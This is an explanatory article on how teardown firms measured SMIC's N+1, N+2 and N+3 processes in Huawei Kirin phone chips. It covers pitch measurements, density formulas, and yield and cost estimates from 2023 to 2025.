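# Teardown measurements of SMIC's process nodes in Huawei Kirin chips, 2023–2025

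## How a teardown measures a manufacturing process

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it manufactures chips that other companies design. One of its customers is Huawei, whose design arm, HiSilicon, develops the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and the Ascend accelerators for AI data centres. TSMC of Taiwan, the industry leader, made Huawei's best chips until US export controls ended the arrangement in late 2020. Huawei then turned to the American supplier Qualcomm for its flagship phones' processors. In 2023 it returned to its own processor, the Kirin 9000S, in the Mate 60 Pro phone.

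Huawei did not say where the chip came from. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reports that the phone's specifications advertised satellite calls but gave no information on the processor's power. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made the chip on a 7nm process.

"7nm" is the name of a process node, meaning a generation of manufacturing technology. No part of the chip measures seven nanometres, and the reference site WikiChip describes the term as "simply a commercial name". SMIC's first three generations of 7nm-class process are called N+1, N+2 and N+3. SMIC has published no roadmap for them, which makes physical analysis especially important as evidence, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Analysts can buy the phone and measure the chip inside without relying on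 what SMIC or Huawei announces.

Teardowns also settle rumours. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* reported a Kirin 9020 made on the same N+2 process as the previous year's chip, rather than the 5nm Kirin 9100 that people had expected before Huawei released the Mate 70 in 2024.

### Who takes the chips apart

TechInsights has had little competition for decades. It is owned by private equity investors, including Oakley Capital and CVC. CVC's *TechInsights acquires Strategy Analytics* (2022) describes it as selling syndicated content to the world's largest companies. TechInsights' customers include chipmakers, patent litigators and investors. It makes summaries public, but readers need an account, and often a paid subscription, to see the full tables of dimensions and the reconstructed process steps.

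Yole Group, a French market research firm, sells a "reverse costing" study of the Kirin 9000S that combines physical analysis with an estimate of what the chip cost to make. In the study's announcement, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, Yole's analyst said the firm could confirm that the manufacturing differed from that of the earlier TSMC-made Kirin, but that it "assumed" the process was SMIC's N+2. Cross-sections aren't labeled with the factory's name, so the attribution to SMIC is an inference, though a strong one.

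SemiAnalysis, a research firm and newsletter, is a newcomer to teardowns. The first public report from its Oregon teardown laboratory, Ahmad and Wagner's *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, appeared in June 2026. It includes far more free measurements than SemiAnalysis's rivals usually publish, but the materials analysis, process flow and package analysis are only for paying subscribers. The free part also advertises custom teardowns. Its headline compares one SMIC dimension with Intel's newest process, a comparison the article itself calls "cherry picked". SemiAnalysis also said that TechInsights is up for sale and has underinvested in equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A but lags 38%* (2026) noted that nobody had officially confirmed this, and SemiAnalysis is a poor source for it because the two firms compete.

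Hobbyists and independents also contribute to teardown measurements. SemiAnalysis had not opened a Kirin 9020 itself, so it measured the new chip's blocks against a picture of the 9020 from the die photographer Kurnal.

Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reported on 9 October that China had put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list, which bars the firm from doing business with organisations or individuals in China. Ji and Ma, in *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs*, added that the order specifically mentions sharing data with listed firms. The Commerce Ministry accused the listed entities as a group of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, making "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies, but did not mention teardowns.

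The teardowns may have been only part of the reason TechInsights was listed. The timing suggests a connection, because six days before the listing, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported TechInsights' finding of foreign parts in Huawei's AI accelerators. But the list named fourteen entities, many of them in defence, and appeared on the same day as new Chinese export controls on rare earths, shortly before a planned meeting of the two countries' presidents. TechInsights continued its work after the listing, when Huawei launched the Mate 80 and TechInsights analysed the phone's Kirin 9030 chip.

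### From the phone to the cross-section

The basic procedure is old, and it is legal in the United States, where the law protecting chip layouts expressly allows copying for analysis. *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, a 2009 paper by Torrance and James of the teardown firm Chipworks, describes the steps. The analyst opens the phone, photographs the circuit board and removes the processor. In Huawei's phones, a package of memory chips sits on top of the processor's package and must also be removed. Hot or cold acid then dissolves the packaging without damaging the die, the single piece of silicon that carries the circuits.

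A die has a dozen or more layers of wiring above its transistors. Technicians expose each layer in turn by removing the one above it with plasma, liquid etchants and polishing, keeping the surface flat. Software stitches thousands of microscope images of a layer into one picture, on which an analyst can outline the processor cores, graphics units and memory blocks and measure their areas. Comparing these areas with the previous chip's shows whether a core has shrunk, but not why, since a smaller core may come from a denser process or a tidier layout.

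To measure the process itself, the laboratory cuts very thin cross-sections from the die and views them in a transmission electron microscope, which sends electrons through the sample. Many of SemiAnalysis's published images are only 300 to 600 nanometres across, while the die is more than a centimetre wide. A slice across the fins shows their profile and the wires that run parallel to them, and a slice at right angles to the first shows the gates and the remaining wiring layers.

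The window is so small that a cut can miss its target. While looking for logic circuits in the Kirin 9030's graphics unit, Ahmad and Wagner found rows with three fins of one polarity and five of the other, which did not make sense for logic. X-ray spectroscopy, which identifies the elements in a sample, showed that the cut had landed in an adjacent block of memory.

### Pitches and patterning

In these slices, the analysts mostly measure pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next. The channel of a modern transistor is in upright silicon ridges called fins, and fin pitch is the distance from one fin to the next. The gate, which switches the current on and off, lies across the fins, and gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next. Each wiring layer has its own metal pitch, and the layers are numbered from the bottom up as M0, M1, M2 and so on.

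Designers build logic from ready-made blocks of transistors called standard cells, which are laid out in rows of equal height. That height is the other dimension that matters most. On TSMC's first 7nm process, N7, the dense cells are 240 nm high. With M2 wires every 40 nm, six wires fit across a cell.

All these figures carry an error of a nanometre or more. WikiChip lists a fin pitch of 30 nm for N7, while Ahmad and Wagner give 33 nm as the usual figure and measured 34 nm on N6, its close successor. They also measured a pitch of about 43 nm on an N6 wiring layer where it should be about 40 nm, and attributed the difference to wires that happened to be sparse at that spot. They advise readers to treat absolute numbers from a handful of cuts as approximate and to put more trust in comparisons between two chips cut in the same way.

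Analysts use the pitches to infer how the factory printed the lines. Chipmakers print patterns with light, at a wavelength of 193 nm in deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and 13.5 nm in extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines. A single DUV exposure can print lines only down to a certain pitch, which on N7 was about 76 nm. To go finer, the factory prints a set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines. This process, called self-aligned double patterning (SADP), leaves two walls of film in place of each line and so halves the pitch. Repeating it on the film walls, called quadruple patterning (SAQP), cuts the pitch to a quarter of the original, so lines printed 128 nm apart end up 32 nm apart. TSMC used double patterning for the 40 nm wires of N7 and quadruple patterning for its fins. Each extra round adds steps and more chances for one layer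 to be slightly misaligned with the next.

Self-aligned multiple patterning forms the final lines from the two sides of a film, and sometimes from two successive films, so their widths and gaps tend to alternate in a repeating sequence. Finding this sequence at a pitch too fine for double patterning is good evidence of quadruple patterning.

Ahmad and Wagner say their cross-sections can distinguish double from quadruple patterning but do not reveal the wavelength of light used. They declined to assign any layer to EUV even on N6, a process that uses it. The claim that SMIC made these chips without EUV therefore rests mainly on what is known about its access to machines. The measured pitches are consistent with that claim but could not establish it alone. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow (Full) Analysis* uses 3D emulation software to reconstruct a sequence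 of steps that would produce the structures seen under the microscope, but SMIC's actual sequence may differ in places.

### From pitches to density

To compare processes with a single number, analysts calculate logic density in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). The usual formula comes from Mark Bohr of Intel and mixes two standard cells. A NAND gate, one of the simplest logic circuits, gets 60% of the weight, and a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit, gets 40%. Angstronomics, a newsletter on process technology, gives the sizes. The NAND gate has 4 transistors and is 3 gate pitches wide, and the flip-flop has about 32 transistors in 19 gate pitches. Both are one cell height tall. Therefore:

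density = 0.6 × 4 / (3 × gate pitch × cell height) + 0.4 × 32 / (19 × gate pitch × cell height)

≈ 1.474 / (gate pitch × cell height)

To estimate a process's logic density, divide 1.473, the average number of transistors in an area one gate pitch wide and one cell high, by that area. With lengths in nanometres, multiplying the result by a million gives millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). TSMC's N6 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm, so the area is 13,680 nm² and the density is 107.7 MTr/mm².

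N7 has the same gate pitch and cell height but is less dense because the gap between neighbouring cells is wider. Designers interrupt the silicon between cells so that one does not conduct into the next. A double diffusion break does this with two dummy gates, while a single diffusion break uses one insulating trench in the space of a single gate. N7 uses double breaks, which make each cell one gate pitch wider. The NAND gate therefore takes 4 pitches and the flip-flop 20, which lowers the constant from 1.474 to 1.24 and gives a density of 90.6. WikiChip's analysis gives 91.2.

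| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Separation between cells | Calculated density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 57 nm | 240 nm | double break | 90.6 MTr/mm² |
| Intel 10nm | 54 nm | 272 nm | single break | 100.3 MTr/mm² |
| TSMC N6 | 57 nm | 240 nm | single break | 107.7 MTr/mm² |
| TSMC N5 | 51 nm | 210 nm | as wide as a single break | 137.6 MTr/mm² |

Misjudging the break would make the result wrong by almost a fifth, while an error of one nanometre in the gate pitch shifts the N6 figure by less than 2%.

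The N5 row shows that measurement is useful even when a company discloses more than SMIC does. TSMC had advertised N5 as about 1.8 times as dense as N7, from which people calculated a density of 171 MTr/mm². Angstronomics measured the transistors in an Apple processor and got 137.6 MTr/mm². TSMC had based its claim on the area of a complete processor core instead of this formula, and that area varies with how tightly a designer lays out the core.

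These densities are calculated from a formula, not counted on real dies. The formula leaves out memory, analog circuits and external connections, which take up much of a real die. It also assumes the densest cells, although designers often choose larger and faster ones, and ignores whether there is enough wiring to pack the cells tightly. Apple's A14, an N5 chip, has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², or 134 million per square millimetre, which is close to the calculated value. Nvidia's H100, an AI accelerator made on a process from the same family, averages around 92 million. The formula is reasonable for comparing two processes but predicts the number of transistors on a given chip poorly.

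### Yield and cost

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work well enough to sell. The simplest model supposes that fatal defects fall on the wafer at random. If a die has area A, in square centimetres, and the wafer has on average D fatal defects per square centimetre, then the chance that a die escapes all of them is

yield = exp(−A × D)

The Kirin 9030 measures about 1.4 cm². At a hypothetical density of 0.5 defects per cm², about half of the dies would work. At the same defect density, the MediaTek Helio G99, a budget phone chip of about 0.29 cm², would yield 87%, so a yield figure means little without the die size. This calculation tends to underestimate yield because defects cluster in practice and a manufacturer can sell some damaged dies with a core switched off.

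A teardown of a finished phone can measure the die area, A, but not the defect density, D. The die in the phone is one that worked, and ten working dies look the same under a microscope whether SMIC discarded one other die or ninety.

A teardown cannot measure cost either, because the cost of a good die depends on how many dies on its wafer are bad. The contents list of Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro* has a chapter headed "Yields Explanation & Hypotheses" before the wafer and die costs, and TechInsights likewise derives its die costs from an analysis of the process it observed. Such models can be reasonable, since counting patterning steps shows that one wafer needs more machine time than another. But converting that difference into money requires SMIC's equipment costs, throughput and yield, none of which SMIC publishes for these nodes.

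## The Kirin 9000S and SMIC's N+2 process

### From a Bitcoin miner to a phone

SMIC's first 7nm-class chip was found in 2022 in a Bitcoin miner, a machine whose processors repeat one calculation. TechInsights examined the MinerVa processor and identified its process as N+1. The firm's *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* also reported many similarities to TSMC's 7nm process, and some commentators concluded that SMIC had copied it.

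The process analyst Scotten Jones thought the differences were just as striking. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, withheld the exact pitches, which TechInsights sells, but compared them with those of TSMC's 10nm process. N+1 had the same gate and M2 pitches but a larger fin pitch. SMIC made up for this with shorter cells, six M2 tracks high against 8.25 for TSMC's 10nm. It also separated the cells with single diffusion breaks, which TSMC adopted only in its second generation of 7nm. Jones put the logic density at 89 MTr/mm², close to that of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7nm processes, and accepted N+1 as 7nm "class".

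The wide gate pitch interested Jones most. The pitch must fit the gate, an electrical contact and the insulating spacers between them. A shorter gate leaks more current, a narrower contact has more resistance, and a thinner spacer adds unwanted capacitance. Jones took the 10nm-like pitch as a sign that SMIC was still struggling with these problems. The obvious next step was to shrink the pitches to those of TSMC's N7 while keeping the compact cells, and Jones thought SMIC could do this in 2023. Such a process would have a density of 107.7 MTr/mm² by the density formula, matching TSMC's N6.

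In September 2023 TechInsights reported that the Kirin 9000S die measured 107 mm², 2% larger than the 105 mm² die of the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on its 5nm process. The first laboratory results placed the new chip's process between SMIC's 14nm process and other companies' 5nm processes. Measurements of the gates, fins and lowest wires then narrowed it down to 7nm, and identifying features on the die pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer.

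A phone processor requires a more capable process than a mining chip does, because it needs large blocks of memory and other specialised components as well as logic. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s GFCV120 SMIC 7nm (N+2) FinFET Process Advanced CMOS Essentials* describes N+2 as the most advanced process supporting all of these that the firm had found at a Chinese foundry without EUV. The lack of EUV surprised journalists more than engineers. Dick James of TechInsights pointed out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had both made 7nm products without it, though production takes longer and yields are probably lower.

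### What N+2 measures

TechInsights published the N+2 dimensions in a paid report, and the public knows them mainly through a Chinese military forum. Two members, huemens and hvpc, quoted the report in the forum's thread *Chinese semiconductor industry*. According to their posts, 107 mm² is the area inside the protective seal around the circuits, and the whole die measures 10.66 by 10.39 mm, or 110.8 mm². The table combines hvpc's figures with an M0 pitch derived from SemiAnalysis's 2026 report and densities calculated with the formula.

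| | SMIC N+1 | SMIC N+2 | TSMC N7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 37 nm | 33 nm | 30 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 63 nm | 57 nm |
| M0 pitch | – | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| M2 pitch | 44 nm | 42 nm | 40 nm |
| Cell height | 264 nm | 252 nm | 240 nm |
| Separation between cells | single break | single break | double break |
| Calculated density | 88.6 MTr/mm² | 92.8 MTr/mm² | 90.6 MTr/mm² |

A forum post is a weak source for numbers this precise, but these match Ahmad and Wagner's, who also give N+2 a cell height of 252 nm. For most other dimensions, they give only the percentage by which the next process shrank them. Working backwards from those percentages gives a gate pitch of 63 nm, an M0 pitch of 40 nm, and M1 and M2 pitches of 42 nm. They also report that N+2 has three M1 wires for every two gates, which again makes the M1 pitch 42 nm. However, SemiAnalysis had not opened a Kirin 9020, and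 its N+2 figures may also come from TechInsights. The agreement therefore shows that hvpc copied the numbers correctly, but it may not independently confirm them.

The measured cell height of 252 nm is also close to an estimate based on the wiring. In Chen's forum thread *Kirin 9030* (2025), one participant cites TechInsights for a power rail about 65 nm wide and says that four M0 wires run between the rails. If each wire and each gap is 20 nm wide, the cell height would be 245 nm.

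N+1's gate pitch is the least certain entry in the table. Some public lists give it as 66 nm, but that would lower N+1's density to 84.6 MTr/mm², so 63 nm fits Jones's density of 89 MTr/mm² better. If 63 nm is right, SMIC did not shrink the gate pitch between N+1 and N+2, and the difficulty Jones had inferred was still there a year later.

N+2 needed patterning no more elaborate than N7's. Double patterning, which works down to a pitch of about 38 nm, is enough for every wiring layer, and only the fins, at a 33 nm pitch, need quadruple patterning.

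N+2's gate pitch times its cell height is 15,876 nm², which gives a density of 92.8 MTr/mm². That is about 5% higher than N+1 and 2% higher than N7, even though N+2's fins, gates and cells are all larger than N7's. The higher density comes from N+2's single diffusion break, since the same dimensions with double breaks would give only 78 MTr/mm².

In the same post, hvpc gave a higher estimate of about 104 MTr/mm², reasoning that density had risen by roughly 15% from N+1. But hvpc lists the same gate pitch and the same kind of break for both processes, so the only gain comes from reducing cell height from 264 nm to 252 nm, which raises density by 4.8%. The TSMC figures that hvpc used for comparison may have contributed to the error. Those figures, 96.5 MTr/mm² for N7 and 113.9 for N7+ (TSMC's first EUV process), are both about 6% higher than the formula gives. The N+1 figure of 89 agrees with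 the formula, so an estimate placed between N+1 and N7+ comes out too high.

Estimates of about 114 MTr/mm² have even less support. According to hvpc, many people on social media had assumed that N+2 resembled N7+. With a gate pitch of 63 nm, a density of 113.6 MTr/mm² would require cells 206 nm high, and 104 MTr/mm² would require 225 nm. Measurement error can't plausibly explain the gap between either height and the measured 252 nm.

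The member huemens multiplied the estimate of 104 million transistors per mm² by the die area and got 11.1 to 11.5 billion transistors for the Kirin 9000S, compared with 15.3 billion for the Kirin 9000. Such counts are unreliable, as hvpc warned. But the two dies are about the same size, and TSMC's 5nm process is 48% denser than N+2 by the formula, so the Kirin 9000S almost certainly has fewer transistors than its predecessor.

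In one comparison, N+2 did better on speed and power than its density suggests. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, compared the small Arm A510 cores in the Kirin 9000S with those in Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, which Samsung made on 4LPX, nominally a much newer process. The cores have the same design, so any difference should come mostly from manufacturing. Performance and power consumption were about equal, which Patel and colleagues attributed partly to Samsung's manufacturing problems.

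### Two more years of N+2

Huawei's next phone processor, the Kirin 9010, came out in April 2024 in the Pura 70 series. iFixit's *Huawei's Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China's Semiconductor Ambitions* reports that the 9010 had the same model number as the 9000S, which is unusual for a new chip, and that the revision code had been raised from GFCV120 to GFCV121. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9010 Powers the Huawei Pura 70 Ultra* identified the process as N+2 "with high confidence". According to iFixit, the prevailing theory was that Huawei had revised the 9000S to raise its yield. The shared model number and the single-digit gain in performance would fit that theory, but neither is evidence that yield improved.

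The Kirin 9020 followed in the Mate 70 late that year. TechInsights found a changed floorplan but the same minimum feature sizes. The die had grown by 15% to 136.6 mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall*. Without smaller features, adding circuits requires more area. By the usual geometric estimate, a 300 mm wafer fits about 575 Kirin 9000S dies but only about 460 Kirin 9020 dies.

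Huawei's laptops twice set off rumours that SMIC had a more advanced process than N+2. In December 2023 Huawei released a laptop with the Kirin 9006C chip, and commentators speculated about a breakthrough. Asia Times reported that TechInsights had found the chip was made by TSMC and delivered before the 2020 cut-off. In May 2025 Huawei launched the Matebook Fold with a new processor, the Kirin X90. Huawei did not name the process, but reports in China said it was SMIC's long-awaited 5nm.

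In *The Chip Insider®* of 2 June, TechInsights' vice chair, Hutcheson (2025), treated Huawei's 5nm as real and a quarter ahead of his 2023 prediction. Three weeks later, after his colleagues had examined the chip, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that it was made on N+2. TechInsights inferred that SMIC probably could not yet make a 5nm-class chip at scale. The inference was reasonable, but a teardown shows only what Huawei put on sale, not what SMIC was running on its test lines. Huawei launched a phone with an N+3 chip five months later.

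### Estimates of yield and capacity

The first widely quoted estimate of SMIC's 7nm yield predates the Mate 60. Donnie Teng, an analyst at the investment bank Nomura, told Nikkei in 2023 that the yield was "believed to be quite low, at about 50%". Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield* noted that this figure might refer to N+1. After the launch, Global Voices' *In China, questions remain ahead of Huawei's launch of Mate 60 phone* (2023) stated that it did refer to N+1, then concluded that the new chip must cost many times more than its rivals. But a 50% yield only doubles the cost of a working chip compared with a perfect yield, so it cannot make the chip many times more expensive.

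Patel and colleagues were far more optimistic about yield. Their sources in China put the defect density at about 0.14 per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's on N5 and N6. Under the random-defect model, that gives a yield of 86% for a die of 1.108 cm². They called some commentators' claims of a 10% yield "nonsense". They admitted that the defect figure was hearsay, but noted that the transistors in TechInsights' images looked clean and uniform. They also noted that different Mate 60 phones performed much alike, whereas a manufacturer with poor yields tends to relax its standards and sell chips that vary more.

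Neither observation is strong evidence. The imaged chip came from a phone, so it had already passed SMIC's tests, and Huawei could get uniform phones by discarding many slow chips. Patel and colleagues said the more important unknown was the share of chips that work but miss their speed or power targets. Defect density does not include that share.

In February 2024 the Financial Times, citing unnamed experts, reported that SMIC's 7nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. Asia Times, summarising the report, cited press figures that put TSMC's 7nm yield at 93.5% in 2019, a third of which is 31%. It also cited analysts' estimates, reported by Reuters, that SMIC's yield was below 50%.

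Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen gave the only estimate that follows N+2's yield over time. His 2025 research note, quoted in LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, put it below 40% at launch in late 2023 and at 60–70% by 2025. He based this on "supply chain checks", meaning unnamed contacts at suppliers and customers. In the same article, the consultant Sam Wang estimated yields of 25% to 46% for three Huawei chips on a 7nm-class process, which he calculated from assumptions about multi-patterning, without production data. The 46% is presumably for the phone processor, the smallest of the three.

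TD Cowen's figures are the most believable of these, but only as rough estimates. Their low starting yield matches reports from the Financial Times and Reuters, and yields normally rise as a factory gains experience. Patel and colleagues' 86% is hard to reconcile with the other 2023 estimates unless many chips without fatal defects still failed to meet speed or power requirements.

In 2023, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC's first 7nm factory to have 15 suitable lithography machines by mid-2024. If each machine prints 165 layers an hour around the clock and every wafer needs 60 layers, the factory could make about 30,000 wafers a month. TD Cowen's 2025 estimate was lower, at around 20,000, of which Huawei took about 15,000. In February 2026, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* cited a Nikkei report that put China's total for 7nm-class and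 better chips below 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years.

Some of the growth is to come from Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on the government's orders. Hua Hong can now make 7nm-class chips and was expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (heise online).

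Shortages of Huawei phones could come from poor yield or from too few wafers. iFixit took the order backlogs for the Mate 60 and Pura 70 as evidence of poor yield. Asia Times relayed a report in The Information that Huawei and SMIC had planned to make 2.5 million chips before the Mate 70's launch and had missed the target. At a yield of 40%, a wafer of Kirin 9020s gives about 184 working chips, so 2.5 million chips would take about 13,600 wafers. That is less than one month of the supply TD Cowen later attributed to Huawei. Either Huawei was getting far fewer wafers than that in 2024 or it was using most of them for other chips.

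### The price of a working chip

The Financial Times also reported, citing three people close to Chinese chip designers, that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for its 5nm and 7nm products. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* and Asia Times both repeated the figure, but neither specified whether the premium applied to a wafer or to a working chip.

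If SMIC charges by the wafer, as contract chipmakers usually do, the customer pays for the bad dies too. For dies of equal size:

price relative to TSMC's = wafer price ratio × (TSMC yield / SMIC yield)

If SMIC's wafers cost 40–50% more than TSMC's and its yield is a third of TSMC's, a working chip costs 4.2 to 4.5 times as much. If the 40–50% premium instead applies to working chips, each costs 1.4 to 1.5 times as much. A chip that would cost $20 from TSMC would cost $84–90 from SMIC in the first case and $28–30 in the second.

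The table applies the per-wafer premium to each yield estimate. It takes TSMC's yield as 93.5% and uses the Kirin 9000S's die area to convert between yield and defect density.

| Estimate | SMIC yield | Defects per cm² | Price of a working chip, relative to TSMC's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, 2023 | 86% | 0.14 | 1.5–1.6 |
| TD Cowen for 2025, in LaPedus | 60–70% | 0.32–0.46 | 1.9–2.3 |
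| Nomura, 2023, in Tom's Hardware | 50% | 0.63 | 2.6–2.8 |
| TD Cowen for late 2023, in LaPedus | under 40% | over 0.83 | at least 3.3–3.5 |
| Financial Times, 2024, in Asia Times | under 31% | over 1.05 | at least 4.2–4.5 |

A per-chip premium is hard to reconcile with the lowest yields. If SMIC got a third as many working chips from a wafer as TSMC and charged 1.5 times as much for each, it would earn half as much per wafer, which would be hard to sustain without state support. At TD Cowen's later yield figures, SMIC would earn roughly as much per wafer as TSMC, so a per-chip premium becomes plausible.

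These are prices, and SMIC's own costs are even less certain. SMIC's operating profit fell 85.2% in the second quarter of 2023, which Global Voices saw as a possible sign that the new process was expensive. But most of SMIC's revenue came from chips on 40nm and older processes, so the fall is weak evidence of what N+2 costs. The announcement of Yole Group's cost study gives no figure for the Kirin 9000S.

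## The Kirin 9030 and SMIC's N+3 process

Huawei launched the Mate 80 in November 2025 with a new processor, the Kirin 9030, but gave few technical details. Observers had guessed that it used a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. On 11 December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a new process, N+3. The firm called it a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm class that was still "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

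A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". This description is more favorable, but it comes from a general summary of the phone, including its screen and cameras, so the earlier comparison of dimensions deserves more weight.

TechInsights gave the dimensions only to subscribers, so others had to guess them. In *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, Tom's Hardware quoted TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, who called N+3 a "scaled extension" of N+2. Tom's Hardware took this to mean that the fin and gate pitches had barely changed. Six months later, SemiAnalysis measured the gate pitch and found a larger change.

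### N+3 measured against TSMC's N6

Ahmad and Wagner cut open a Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes on N+3, and a MediaTek Helio G99, which TSMC makes on N6. SMIC and TSMC developed these processes from earlier 7nm ones, but TSMC prints some N6 layers with EUV. The N6 wiring pitches in the table are nominal values.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | 33 nm | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
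| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| M0 wires between power rails | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Calculated density | 92.8 MTr/mm² | 113.4 MTr/mm² | 107.7 MTr/mm² |

SMIC cut both the gate pitch and the cell height by 9.5%. Each cut alone would raise density by about 10.5%, and together they raise it by 22%. The gate pitch now matches that of TSMC's N7, which Jones had thought SMIC could achieve in 2023. N+3 is 5% denser than N6, entirely because its cells are shorter.

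On N+3, SMIC puts the gate's electrical contact directly over the working part of the gate, which TSMC does not do on N6. The contact usually sits in the gap between the n-type and p-type transistors, so moving it allows a narrower gap and a shorter cell. It also brings the contact very close to the source and drain contacts, so a small misalignment can cause a short circuit. Ahmad and Wagner compare this feature only with N6, so SMIC may already have used it on N+2.

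The most aggressive change is in M0, the lowest wiring layer. Its 32.5 nm pitch is too fine for double patterning, so SMIC needed quadruple patterning, which it had previously needed only for the fins. The tighter pitch let SMIC fit five M0 wires between the power rails instead of four, even though the cell is shorter.

A 55 nm power rail, five wires averaging about 23 nm and six gaps of about 10 nm add up to roughly 228 nm, which matches the measured cell height. By the same arithmetic, four wires would have fitted at a pitch of about 38 nm, which is at the limit of double patterning. The density formula ignores wiring, so SMIC could probably have reached the same calculated density of 113.4 MTr/mm² without quadruple patterning at M0, but designers would have had less room to connect the transistors.

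Factories make these wires by etching trenches and filling them with copper. The cross-sections show that the M0 trenches narrow towards the bottom much more than those of M1 and M2 on the same chip. The barrier material that lines each trench has built up at the base, where it appears as a bright foot. A slight taper is deliberate, because it helps copper fill the trench without leaving holes. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the rest of the taper to the tight pitch and the trench's depth relative to its width. The barrier conducts poorly, so a wire with more barrier and less copper has a higher resistance.

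N+3's fins look better than N6's. They are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on N6, and their tops are less rounded. Making a fin taller lets it carry more current, and making it narrower gives the gate better control over that current. But Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030, with two fins per transistor. TSMC also offers N6 cells with three, which designers use for circuits that must switch quickly.

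### Smaller cores and caches

Based on the measured dimensions, a logic cell spanning the same number of gate pitches takes up 18% less area on N+3 than on N+2. The Kirin 9030's medium-sized CPU core has almost the same design as the Kirin 9020's but is about 22% smaller. The largest core, excluding its private cache, shrank by 21%. Each graphics unit shrank by about 28%, even though Huawei added ray-tracing hardware. Any shrinkage well beyond 18% probably comes from more efficient layout.

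Cache memory shrank by about as much as logic. A 128 KiB block of the cache shared by the whole chip shrank 18%, from 0.0477 to 0.0392 mm². This reduction is less impressive because N+2's memory cells were unusually large for a 7nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's smallest memory cell takes up 0.026 µm², close to the size on TSMC's N7 and N6. They had to estimate it because their cut landed on a larger type of cell.

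Huawei used the saved area for more circuits. The Kirin 9030 has four medium CPU cores instead of the Kirin 9020's three, six graphics units instead of four, an extra AI core and larger caches. Its die is about 140 mm², almost the same size as the Kirin 9020's.

### Why a finer M0 pitch does not beat Intel 18A

N+3's 32.5 nm M0 pitch is finer than the 36 nm that Ahmad and Wagner report for Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A. 18A supports a 32 nm pitch, but Intel chose a looser one for Panther Lake, partly because the chip relies heavily on larger, faster cells.

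The two M0 layers also have different functions. SMIC's power rails and signal wires share the limited space on the front of the chip. Intel delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves the front for signals, so the wires don't need to be as fine. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel has said this raises density by roughly 10% and allows looser pitches.

M0 wires only connect transistors within a cell. The density of a whole block also depends on the layers above, the resistance of the wires and the cells themselves. By the usual formula, N+3 is 38% less dense than Intel's densest 18A cells, which implies a density of about 184 MTr/mm² for the 18A cells. 18A also uses a newer type of transistor, whose gate surrounds the channel.

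### How far N+3 is behind TSMC

TSMC's N5, at 137.6 MTr/mm², is 21% denser than N+3, and TSMC's newest processes are about twice as dense as N+3. Ahmad and Wagner calculate 460 MTr/mm² for an AMD accelerator that stacks an N2 die on an N3P die, an average of 230 MTr/mm² per layer.

SMIC's lag behind TSMC, measured in years, has not shrunk since N+2. LaPedus dates TSMC's 7nm process to 2018 and SMIC's to 2023, five years later. TSMC used N5 for Huawei's Kirin 9000 in 2020. N+3, whose density is about halfway between those of N7 and N5, reached phones in late 2025, seven years after N7 and five years after N5. By then TSMC, Samsung and Intel were preparing to produce 2nm-class chips in volume.

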